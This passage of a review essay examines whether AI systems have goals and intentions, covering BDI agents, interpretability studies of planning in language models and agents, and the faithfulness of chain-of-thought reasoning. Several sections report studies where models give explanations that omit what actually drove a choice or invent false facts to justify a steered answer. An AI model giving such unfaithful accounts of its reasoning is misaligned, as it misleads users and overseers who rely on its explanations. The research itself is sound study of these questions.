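Taken literally, this condition is stricter than Bratman's theory. The woman with a hotel booked in Daytona Beach would have to keep her plan after hearing about the hurricane, as long as she could still get there. Creel's (2005) thesis, also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, cites a looser condition from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, which also lets an agent drop an intention when the original reason for it no longer holds.

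Someone else can fulfil a person's persistent goal that *p*, as when a colleague puts a full glass on the woman's desk, so having such a goal is not enough for intention. Cohen and Levesque therefore define intending to do an action *a* as having a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing that one was about to do it. Intending an outcome *p* is having a persistent goal of having brought *p* about oneself, after believing that one could and accepting the particular action as a way of doing it.

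The belief requirement rules out the case where a climber loses his grip before he thinks he is about to let go, but it does not clearly rule out the case where he loses his grip because that thought unnerves him.

Creel and colleagues set out to repair three faults that Munindar Singh had found in the theory in 1992:

- Someone who has just rung a bell believes that she has rung it, so she cannot have a persistent goal of having rung it, and cannot intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues add an expected outcome to the intention. The second ring is meant to warn whoever is within earshot now.
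- An agent has to know every step in advance, so it cannot hold two intentions and work out along the way how to combine them. They distinguish a weak intention, which needs at most a partial plan, from a strong one, which includes a belief that the plan is now being carried out. They compare these to Searle's prior intention and intention in action.
- Under certain conditions, the theory implies that a persistent goal will come true even if the agent does nothing about it. They add an assumption that agents do not procrastinate forever.

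The first repair is relevant to whether people intend actions or states of affairs, because it makes even an intention to act depend on some result.

Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for artificial agents as well as an approximate theory of human action. A program can meet this specification without containing anything that looks like a persistent goal, as long as its beliefs and choices change in the right pattern. Rao and Georgeff also acknowledge that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have a data structure for each. They recommend separate structures because these make a program easier to build and check, and help it communicate with people. So the first condition of the goal-representation definition, that an inner state represents something, comes from how programmers build these systems, not from Cohen and Levesque's formula.

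### A delivery robot and a blocked corridor

Rao and Georgeff's program repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

1. It reads a queue of recent events and lists the options for responding to them.
2. It selects some of these options.
3. It adds the selected options to its store of intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, it carries out that action.
5. It collects new events, such as sensor readings, and updates its beliefs.
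6. It drops goals and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

In the practical version, programmers write a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. The program stores an intention as a stack of plans, with the overall plan at the bottom and the current subplan on top.

Suppose an office robot receives a request at half past two to take a parcel to room 214 by three o'clock. It also has a request to fetch some empty boxes from the basement. The program finds a plan for each, selects the parcel because of the deadline, and leaves the boxes among its desires. It adds the delivery plan to its intentions. That plan has the subgoal of getting to room 214, and the shortest way there is along the east corridor, so the stack now contains:

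- go along the east corridor
- get to room 214
- deliver the parcel

On each cycle the robot moves about a metre. Halfway there, its camera detects that someone has filled the corridor with chairs. The program updates its belief that the corridor is clear and drops the top plan as impossible, but the two below it remain. On the next cycle it searches for another way to reach room 214. The east corridor plan's precondition now fails, but the atrium plan's holds, so the program puts the atrium plan on top of the stack and the robot turns round. When someone in room 214 takes the parcel, the program drops the delivery plan and can select the boxes.

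This robot meets all four conditions of the goal-representation definition. The entry "parcel in room 214" represents an outcome, and the program stores it before the robot moves. The same words may appear in the belief store after the delivery, but the earlier entry is a goal because the program uses it to choose actions. The shopper's list likewise differs from the detective's only in its use. The entry also seems to pass Ward's test, since it can lead to the same outcome by different routes. An engineer could check whether the entry produces the behaviour by deleting it, along with the plans above it, during the trip. If it does, the robot should stop heading for room 214.

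### How often to reconsider

Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of commitment, which differ in what can make the program drop an intention. A blindly committed program rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intention, so the robot would keep trying to get through the chairs. A single-minded program accepts new beliefs, so the robot would give up if it detected that chairs blocked the atrium too. An open-minded program also accepts new desires. If the recipient cancels the parcel, the open-minded robot turns back, but the single-minded one delivers it anyway, because delivery is still possible.

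The single-minded robot would therefore fail a version of the outcome-devaluation test that psychologists use on rats. It would keep working for an outcome it no longer had any reason to pursue, even though the goal was in its memory and controlling its wheels. This is another reason not to infer from a failed devaluation test that an animal does not represent a goal.

A program can also reconsider constantly, whether or not anything important has changed. Suppose that comparing all the robot's jobs and routes takes four seconds and moving a metre takes one. A 60-metre trip takes 64 seconds if the robot compares them once, but five minutes if it compares them before every metre. Comparing them that often would let it notice a better option almost immediately, which could be worth the delay in a building where jobs and obstacles change every few seconds.

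OASIS, the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, was being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data in 1995. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent responsible for the landing order was single-minded, in that it kept to its schedule until it believed either that every plane had landed or that the next one could not arrive on time. If the wind changed but all the planes could still meet their times, the agent did not recalculate, even though a better order might have become available.

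### Does calling it an intention make it one?

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He thought a researcher who did this was "merely begging the question", and should instead call the part "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood something. Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and adds that such names can mislead the public and even influence how experts think about their own systems.

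McDermott's test applies well to the delivery robot. If a programmer renames the intention store "G0034" throughout the code, the robot still takes the parcel to room 214 and goes round the chairs. The name doesn't affect what the robot does, so it cannot be evidence that the robot has intentions.

But a functionalist, who holds that something is an intention because of what it does, can use the same result in reply. The renamed item still ends the comparison between the parcel and the boxes, prompts a search for routes, and keeps the robot on its task. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued that we can legitimately ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person" (quoted by Creel). A colleague who hears that the robot intends to deliver the parcel learns that it will probably try another way if it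 meets an obstacle, just as she would if she heard the same about a courier.

It is debatable whether the word "intention" tells us as much about a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program as it does about a person. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* (Bridewell, 2022) argues that terms like "intention" are "not nearly as rich" in BDI research as in everyday use. For example, people expect an intention to direct attention, so someone who knows that a driver is busy changing the radio station can predict that she may miss a clearly marked exit. A BDI program's intentions need not affect its attention in this way. People would also expect a robot that meets a door it cannot open to ask for help, learn a new skill or make a tool. A delivery robot running a BDI program can do these things only if someone has written plans for them.

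These are good reasons to think that the robot's intentions are limited, but a person with few skills and a poor imagination can still intend to deliver a parcel. The functionalist reply seems to avoid this difficulty if intentions only have to do the work Bratman described, but it is weaker if they must also have all the connections to attention and learning that Bridewell lists.

McDermott's warning applies more strongly to programs in which an intention is little more than a label. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) describes a social simulation in which a language model chooses each simulated person's action from several inputs, including one called "Intention". The formula for this choice does not specify how long an intention lasts or when the program should drop it. Unlike in the delivery robot, where the word "intention" was only a label for the programmers, renaming this input might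 change the behaviour, because a language model responds to the words it is given.

### Stored intentions in language-model agents

Recent designs often combine a language model with a conventional program that tracks commitments. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), intentions in such agents are structured plans, queued tool calls or workflows. The language model may draft a plan, but the surrounding program has to adopt, monitor and revise it according to explicit rules. The program then follows the plan step by step unless something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too high a risk. This is close to Rao and Georgeff's cycle, with a language model suggesting the options.

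Using a language model to choose an agent's actions also brings back the problem of slow deliberation, which led designers to store intentions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) warns that language models can be too slow and expensive for agents that must respond in real time, which is a reason not to consult one before every step. The review considers it relatively clear that language models lack beliefs and desires in the human sense, but finds the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework useful for organising what the agents do.

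Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that a standing intention can lie dormant, be deferred or be revised, so having one does not determine when to act on it. His main concern is how an agent should make that decision. In his example, a personal assistant program receives a critical warning from a work system, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It should pass on the warning now, mention the lack of movement at the next pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages said a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first.

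Ferreira's work is theoretical, but it addresses a gap in the goal-representation definition. If an intention is a state that would produce behaviour in suitable circumstances, someone building an agent has to specify those circumstances, and sometimes the agent should wait before acting on its goal.

Other designs make stored intentions available for inspection. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) provides a standard format for recording an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as they change, so that a running program can query them. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes a shared store for registering, monitoring and retiring intentions across many agents. Older coordination methods, such as having agents bid for tasks, keep no lasting record of why each agent is acting. A shared store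 fits the definition less well because the goal representation is no longer inside any one agent, although each agent can still read it before acting.

Some researchers instead train neural networks to represent intentions within BDI programs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of this work, finds that the approach is becoming more common, but that the learned representations are mostly implicit and lack transparency. An engineer cannot look up an implicit intention as she could look up the parcel's destination.

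## Goals and plans inside trained neural networks

Unlike the delivery robot, a trained network has no separate store for goals. If it has goals, researchers have to find them in its activations.

The goal-representation definition suggests four tests:

1. Researchers can read the goal from the activations before the behaviour begins.
2. When they alter the state they have read, the behaviour changes as predicted.
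3. The goal stays available over several steps.
4. The goal affects the means as well as the end.

Probing can provide the first test and steering the second. Persistence is not part of the definition, but a state that vanished at once could not guide anything that takes time. Showing that the state affects the means helps to distinguish a goal from a mere trigger. Ward similarly requires that a directive representation be able to reach its outcome in different ways.

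Being able to predict a model's later words from its internal state is weak evidence that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output several tokens ahead, although the task needs no planning. Experiments that alter the internal state can also mislead. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" first whatever the capital was, so representing Austin did not affect that word. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write the words that prepare for it (backward planning).

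Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model has to continue with "a" or "an" before it names the profession. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers then used an auxiliary network to pick out features, which are patterns of activation that ideally each correspond to one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their strength by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong.

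Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together. They froze the other features and repeated the experiment. Most of the effect disappeared, so the influence seems to run through intermediate features that favour "an". This is a plan, though it covers only the two words "an accountant".

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

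Verse is a harder test, because the rhyme comes several words after the line starts. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not improvise most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

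*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed "rabbit" and the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its ending. The researchers could also inject a word that did not fit, such as "green", using a feature they had found in a different poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The poems had different subjects, so the model had to compose different sentences to reach the same word, which is close to what Ward asks for.

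According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the Anthropic researchers reported that the features were active only at the line break and that steering worked only there. So the model did not keep the planned word active while it wrote. But a language model stores what it computed for earlier tokens and can draw on those results later through a mechanism called attention, which is presumably how the plan lasted. Human intentions, such as the plan to go to Daytona Beach, can also last without being constantly in mind.

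The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan. They gave no figure for how strongly they steered the model. Outsiders cannot repeat the whole experiment because the model and the auxiliary network belong to Anthropic.

### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method that works on models anyone can download. They chose ten families of rhyming words and had another model write 105 first lines for each, keeping 20 of these for testing. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they computed

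s = 1.5 × (h₂ − h₁),

where h₁ is the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick" and h₂ is the average for lines that rhyme with "pain". They added s to the activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line 50 times for each test line.

The method worked on all 23 models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The exceptions were versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B that had not been further trained to follow instructions, which were among the worst at rhyming.

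Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this more systematically, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. If the second line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should often return to that rhyme without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance, at similar rates for steered and unsteered lines. Steering at the end of a question also changed whether a model wrote "a" or "an" before its answer.

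This is good evidence that something at the end of the first line influences the whole of the next, but weaker evidence of a plan. All the models responded to steering at the *last word*, which is also the word the next line has to rhyme with. Changing the activations there may have roughly the same effect as replacing "sick" with "pain" in the poem. The model would then have a false belief about the first line, without having a goal for the second. The steering vector may also carry some of the subject matter of lines that end in words like "light", which could affect the middle of the next line even if the model has no plan for how to end it.

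The first of these objections applies less to steering at the line break. That steering had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the effect mainly to two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Setting only those two heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect in the four couplets they examined.

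### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) directly compared reading a model's activations with altering them. Using probes, they could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then used activation patching, which replaced the activations at a single point with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme.

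In Gemma-3-27B, substituting the last word's activations changed the rhyme in the early layers but had little effect from around layer 30. At about the same depth, substituting the activations at the line break began to change the rhyme, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, substituting the line-break activations had almost no effect at any layer. Those activations contained information about the rhyme in both models, but the models used the last word's activations to produce it.

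Jacopin tested steering in smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He injected the word "around" at the line break of poems whose natural rhyme was "about". A version of Gemma 2 began the next line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original rhyme. The intervention changed almost every line, but it only triggered a word and did not give the model a new goal.

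In case he had injected the wrong features, Jacopin then replaced all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem that differed only in its last word. Gemma 2 switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, and the difference was not significant. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Anthropic result applies but does not refute it.

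Hanna and Ameisen found that in the larger Qwen-3 models they studied, features for being near the end of a line of poetry become active partway through the second line. Only then does the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the sound at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. When they kept steering but swapped in the line the model would have written without it, the model reached the new rhyme just as often, so the words that steering had changed did not help produce the rhyme.

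That seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found that the words do lead up to the rhyme. But the tests differ. A weak influence on the middle of the line could beat chance when the first line is missing, yet be too small to matter when steering already pushes the model towards the rhyme. Forward planning of the kind found in Haiku is therefore probably real but uncommon in the open models tested. It depends on more than size, since it appears in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama-3.1-70B. Within a model family, however, signs of planning tend to grow with size, so we can't assume that much larger models also improvise.

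### Is a planned word a goal?

The features for "rabbit" don't mark the word as something to be written. Hanna and Ameisen note that planned-word features in their models appear simply to represent the word. As with the shopper's list and the detective's, the difference between planning a word and only representing it must come from how the system uses the features.

A language model learns by predicting text, so "rabbit" might be a forecast of how the line will end, though an unusual one, since the model then writes the words that make it come true. One test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line. A forecast should weaken as that ending becomes less likely, whereas a model with "rabbit" as its goal should tend to find another way to reach it.

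Even if "rabbit" is a goal, it may not be an intention, because "habit" was active at the same line break. Someone who has two endings in mind has not yet settled on either, and the state that Anthropic found looks more like a list of candidate endings.

There is some evidence that models can keep a represented item available while doing another task. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, its activations contained 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the text. The study also shows that such a state can control only some of a model's behaviour. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations as it read a Spanish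 passage, it said the passage was in French but continued it in Spanish.

### Routes through a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, with no built-in procedure for looking ahead.

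The researchers trained simple probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also changed before the player moved. In one puzzle, the network first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps, the decoded routes matched its later moves better.

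To test whether these routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The network normally takes the short route, so they altered its activations to represent the long one and counted a success only if it then solved the puzzle by that route. At the network's last layer, this worked in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size. At the first layer, the advantage over random changes in the pushing levels was smaller, 56.2% against 31.5%.

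This network passes the tests of reading and altering more clearly than most of the language models do. Persistence is less certain because the researchers blocked the short route in the activations again at every step. Their results therefore do not show that an altered plan would have lasted by itself.

The experiment also made the network take a worse route, but it still put the boxes on the targets. Piaget looked for this pattern in infants, where the means change and the end stays the same. But this result doesn't show whether any state represents "boxes on targets" as the outcome to be achieved, because the trained policy may just tend to fill targets. The best candidate for an intention is more specific, such as getting *this* box to *that* target. The decoded routes specify that pairing before the push, and the network sometimes switches a box to a different target when a better arrangement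 is available.

### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a goal square in grids written out as text. The prompt specifies the goal, so the experiment tests whether the model represents and pursues a goal it has been given.

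The model's behaviour looked goal-directed. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, and when a door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But in grids with a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. If so, an association from training interfered with the goal in the prompt, much as someone who has moved the kitchen bin may still go to the old corner out of habit.

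The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the activations. They classified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even in the largest grids. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them bring the agent closer to the goal. The comparison is still useful, because an agent can make a wrong move while pursuing its goal.

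A different probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 42% of the time using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66% using activations from afterwards. For longer sequences, the earlier activations were more informative, but even with them the probe got the first five moves all correct in only 7% of cases. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because people and programs crossing a grid tend to keep going in the same direction.

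Altering the model's internal state mostly failed to change its moves. Arghal and colleagues substituted activations from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The moves changed only if they did this in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid. The map and the plan can be read before the model moves, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it is still unclear whether they produce the moves.

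### Calling every state before the output an intention

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, defines intention much more broadly, with a language model's "intention state" being its activations in a chosen set of layers at the last token of the prompt, just before it selects its first word. "Collapse" is the step from this rich state to a single sequence of words.

The goal-representation definition requires more for an intention than a state that comes before the output. Every network has such a state, including a spam filter before it labels an email, so if that were enough, any system that computes anything would have intentions. The state Vera describes meets only the conditions about timing and causation. It contains the language of the prompt, its topic, its punctuation and much else, and nothing in Vera's definition picks out an outcome to be brought about.

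Nor do his measurements. One is the entropy of the first word,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible first token. If a story is equally likely to begin with "The" or "A", H is 1 bit, whether or not the network has a plan for the ending. Another measures how many independent directions the states vary in from one question to the next. The third is how well a probe can predict whether the answer will be correct. A teacher may be able to tell from a student's face that he is going to fail an exam, but the student does not intend to fail it.

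Vera tried these measures on three models and three sets of questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 34% to 47%. It lowered entropy in Mistral but raised it in Llama, so entropy does not straightforwardly indicate how settled a model is. Vera says he is not claiming that language models have conscious intentions.

His definition is more useful as advice about where to look, but even then it is too restrictive because it covers only the moment before the first word. Hanna and Ameisen's models find their rhyme near the end of the line, so a search confined to Vera's state would miss the point where the rhyme starts to matter.

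### Representing an intention and having one

In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models can represent the goals of whoever wrote the text they process. People write for reasons, so inferring what a writer is trying to do makes the next word easier to predict. A model may therefore contain many representations of intentions that are not its own.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, separates what a sender wants from the words the sender uses. His messages all announce a finished project, such as a birdhouse, in the same words. A preceding sentence indicates whether the sender is proud of the project and wants it recognised, or wants blunt criticism. In all six models he tested, a probe could identify from the activations which response the sender wanted, even when the wording was new to the probe. A classifier given only the words did no better than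 chance.

Three of the models nevertheless often gave feedback to people who wanted recognition. They respected that wish in only 57% to 65% of replies, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. When Kwon steered the first three along a direction related to the sender's wish, their rates rose to between 85% and 98%. But steering at that strength could also make a model ignore an explicit request for criticism.

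Before steering, these models are much like the woman at her desk who hears that her neighbour is thirsty. She represents his goal but may do nothing about it. A probe that finds "wants praise" in a model's activations has found a descriptive representation of the user. Something else produced the feedback, possibly just a habit of being helpful in a particular way. The models that respond well may have a further state directed at congratulating the user, or the user's wish may shape the reply directly. Kwon's experiments do not distinguish these possibilities.

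Alarming words in a model's activations are also easy to mistake for signs of intention. Dehaene and Naccache report that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received fabricated search results, its activations contained "fake" and "fraud". Those words presumably described the search results and are no sign that the model meant to defraud anyone.

Andreas also held that inferred goals can shape what a model writes, much as a writer's own goals would. A represented goal can then pass several of the tests while still belonging to a character, which makes the distinction harder to draw. Suppose a model is continuing a scene in which a thief talks his way into a bank. A probe might read the thief's aim before he speaks, and altering that aim might change both his excuses and where he ends up. If a novelist wrote the same scene, the thief's plan would determine every line of his dialogue, but she would not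 be planning a robbery. Her own intention is to finish the chapter, and that determines when the thief stops talking. Researchers could check whether the thief's aim still influences the model's behaviour after the scene ends, for instance when the next request is to sort out someone's bank statements.

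## What AI systems write about their goals and plans

Agents built on language models often write their plans down, so researchers can read them without the probes and steering they need to find a plan in a network's activations. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a team meeting to Friday. Before using any tool, the agent writes, "I'll check everyone's calendar and then send a new invitation." It then checks the calendars and sends the invitation.

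This sentence could be the agent's intention, if the later steps depend on it. Changing it should then change what the agent does. It could be a report of an intention that already exists in the activations and would have led to the same actions anyway. In that case, changing the sentence should make no difference to the actions, but changing the activations behind it should change both. Or it could be a plausible story about behaviour that has some other cause. Researchers should then be able to change the actions by some other means, and the agent should write equally plausible reasons for the new ones. A sentence can also start as a report and become a cause, as when someone decides to buy butter, writes it on a list and later relies on the list.

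### How a written plan can affect later steps

A language model's output becomes part of its input, so the agent's sentence about the calendars and the invitation can affect every later round. The calendars may add pages of text, but the model's attention mechanism can still retrieve the plan when it is time to send the invitation. The plan is much like the delivery robot's store of intentions, except that a language model can ignore what it has written, while the robot's program has to follow what is in the store.

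Writing also allows longer calculations. The network's fixed number of layers limits how much it can work out before the next token, but it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Llama-3.1-8B multi-step puzzles. It got 18% right when it had to answer at once, which is no better than guessing, and 51% when it could write out its reasoning first.

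### Removing, replacing and shortening the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of two-choice question, such as whether a statement about history contains an anachronism and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer.

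With the ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sport questions, where 52% changed. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answers mostly did not depend on the reasoning. That conclusion may be a little too strong, because a model that guesses between two options will repeat its old answer half the time. If 20% of answers changed, the model could have been guessing on as many as 40%.

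Misleading reasoning had a larger effect, changing more than half of every model's answers on the anachronism questions. Yet Gemma 2 9B, for example, was almost as accurate on these questions without reasoning (87%) as with it (88%). So a model may not need reasoning to answer, but still follow bad reasoning when it is there. The ellipsis test therefore cannot show that written reasoning has no influence when present.

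In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They interrupted each model's reasoning at various points and made it choose an answer immediately. They also used a probe to predict its final answer, and asked another language model whether the text so far had settled on one. On questions that mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the final answer from early on, well before the model reading the text could find it there. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

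To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the outside reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A score near zero means they improved at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its activations. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

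Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without saying so. The word seems unfair because it suggests pretence, and a person who remembers a fact at once may still want to check it. Some of the text also reflects real changes in the model's confidence, since passages where it backtracked or had a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed large shifts.

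### Choices that show up before the reasoning

The answer to a quiz question is closer to a belief than to an intention. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a choice about what to do. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests along with descriptions of the available tools, and recorded whether each model called one.

A probe could predict this choice just before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model called a tool than to one where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cox and colleagues found similar or higher AUCs on most of their tasks. The exception was logical deduction, where AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also tended to improve the models' accuracy most on that task,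 which suggests they often worked out the answer while writing.

The probe may be detecting something other than a decision. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a probe could predict that the model will not call the tool by detecting the model's belief that it doesn't fit the request. Even if the probe detects a leaning towards one choice, the model may still change its mind. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, and the probe became less accurate soon after the reasoning began, before recovering. On Bratman's view an intention ends deliberation, but here the choice seems to stay open for a while.

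### Reasons for a choice that researchers imposed

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the requests and whether the steering was towards or away from a call. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

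In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song, but with steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. In one set of tests, they agreed on 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and in 53 of these they found that it had invented facts or wishes to support the call. Cox and colleagues saw the same thing when they steered models' answers. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify the answer it was being steered towards. In other cases, the steered models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow.

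These explanations fit the story reading well, since they leave out what changed the choice. But nothing in a model's training prepares it for researchers adding numbers to its activations, so the omission is unsurprising. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite a more ordinary example, a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models relied on hidden cues in the prompt but did not mention them in their explanations.

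The steering experiments also do not show that the choice was complete before the reasoning started. Both teams found their steering direction in activations from before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned in writing than when it did not (62% against 29% in one test). The biased reasoning may have fed back into the model and pushed it further, in which case the text helped cause the choice, or steering may have had more tokens to act on.

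### A settled choice or the next word

A probe that predicts the answer partway through a model's reasoning might only be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, probing models just before they first mentioned a wrong candidate on the way to the right answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the upcoming candidate was right 97% of the time, but a probe for the eventual answer was right only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

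Han and colleagues also replaced the model's activations before one candidate's name with those from before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory, but it suggests that the state that produces the next word can be separate from whatever determines the conclusion, much as the motor representation that guides a hand to a suitcase is separate from the plan to go on holiday.

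The result did not hold when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions. Its final answer was much easier to read than the next option it would mention, and was readable even before it had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was not just detecting the correct answer. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding of early answers on similar questions. The worry also matters less for predictions made before the reasoning begins, when the model is not about to write its answer.

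### Saying and doing

Psychologists compare what people say they intend with what they later do. Researchers have made related comparisons with language models, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews several of them. Rudolf Laine and colleagues asked models how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt, and some, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did fairly well. But when two decision rules fitted a situation equally well, every model was only slightly better than chance at predicting which one it would follow.

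Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that each model did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. They took this as a sign that a model has special access to itself. Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself.

Models can also correctly describe tendencies they acquired in training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for the options' features. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices.

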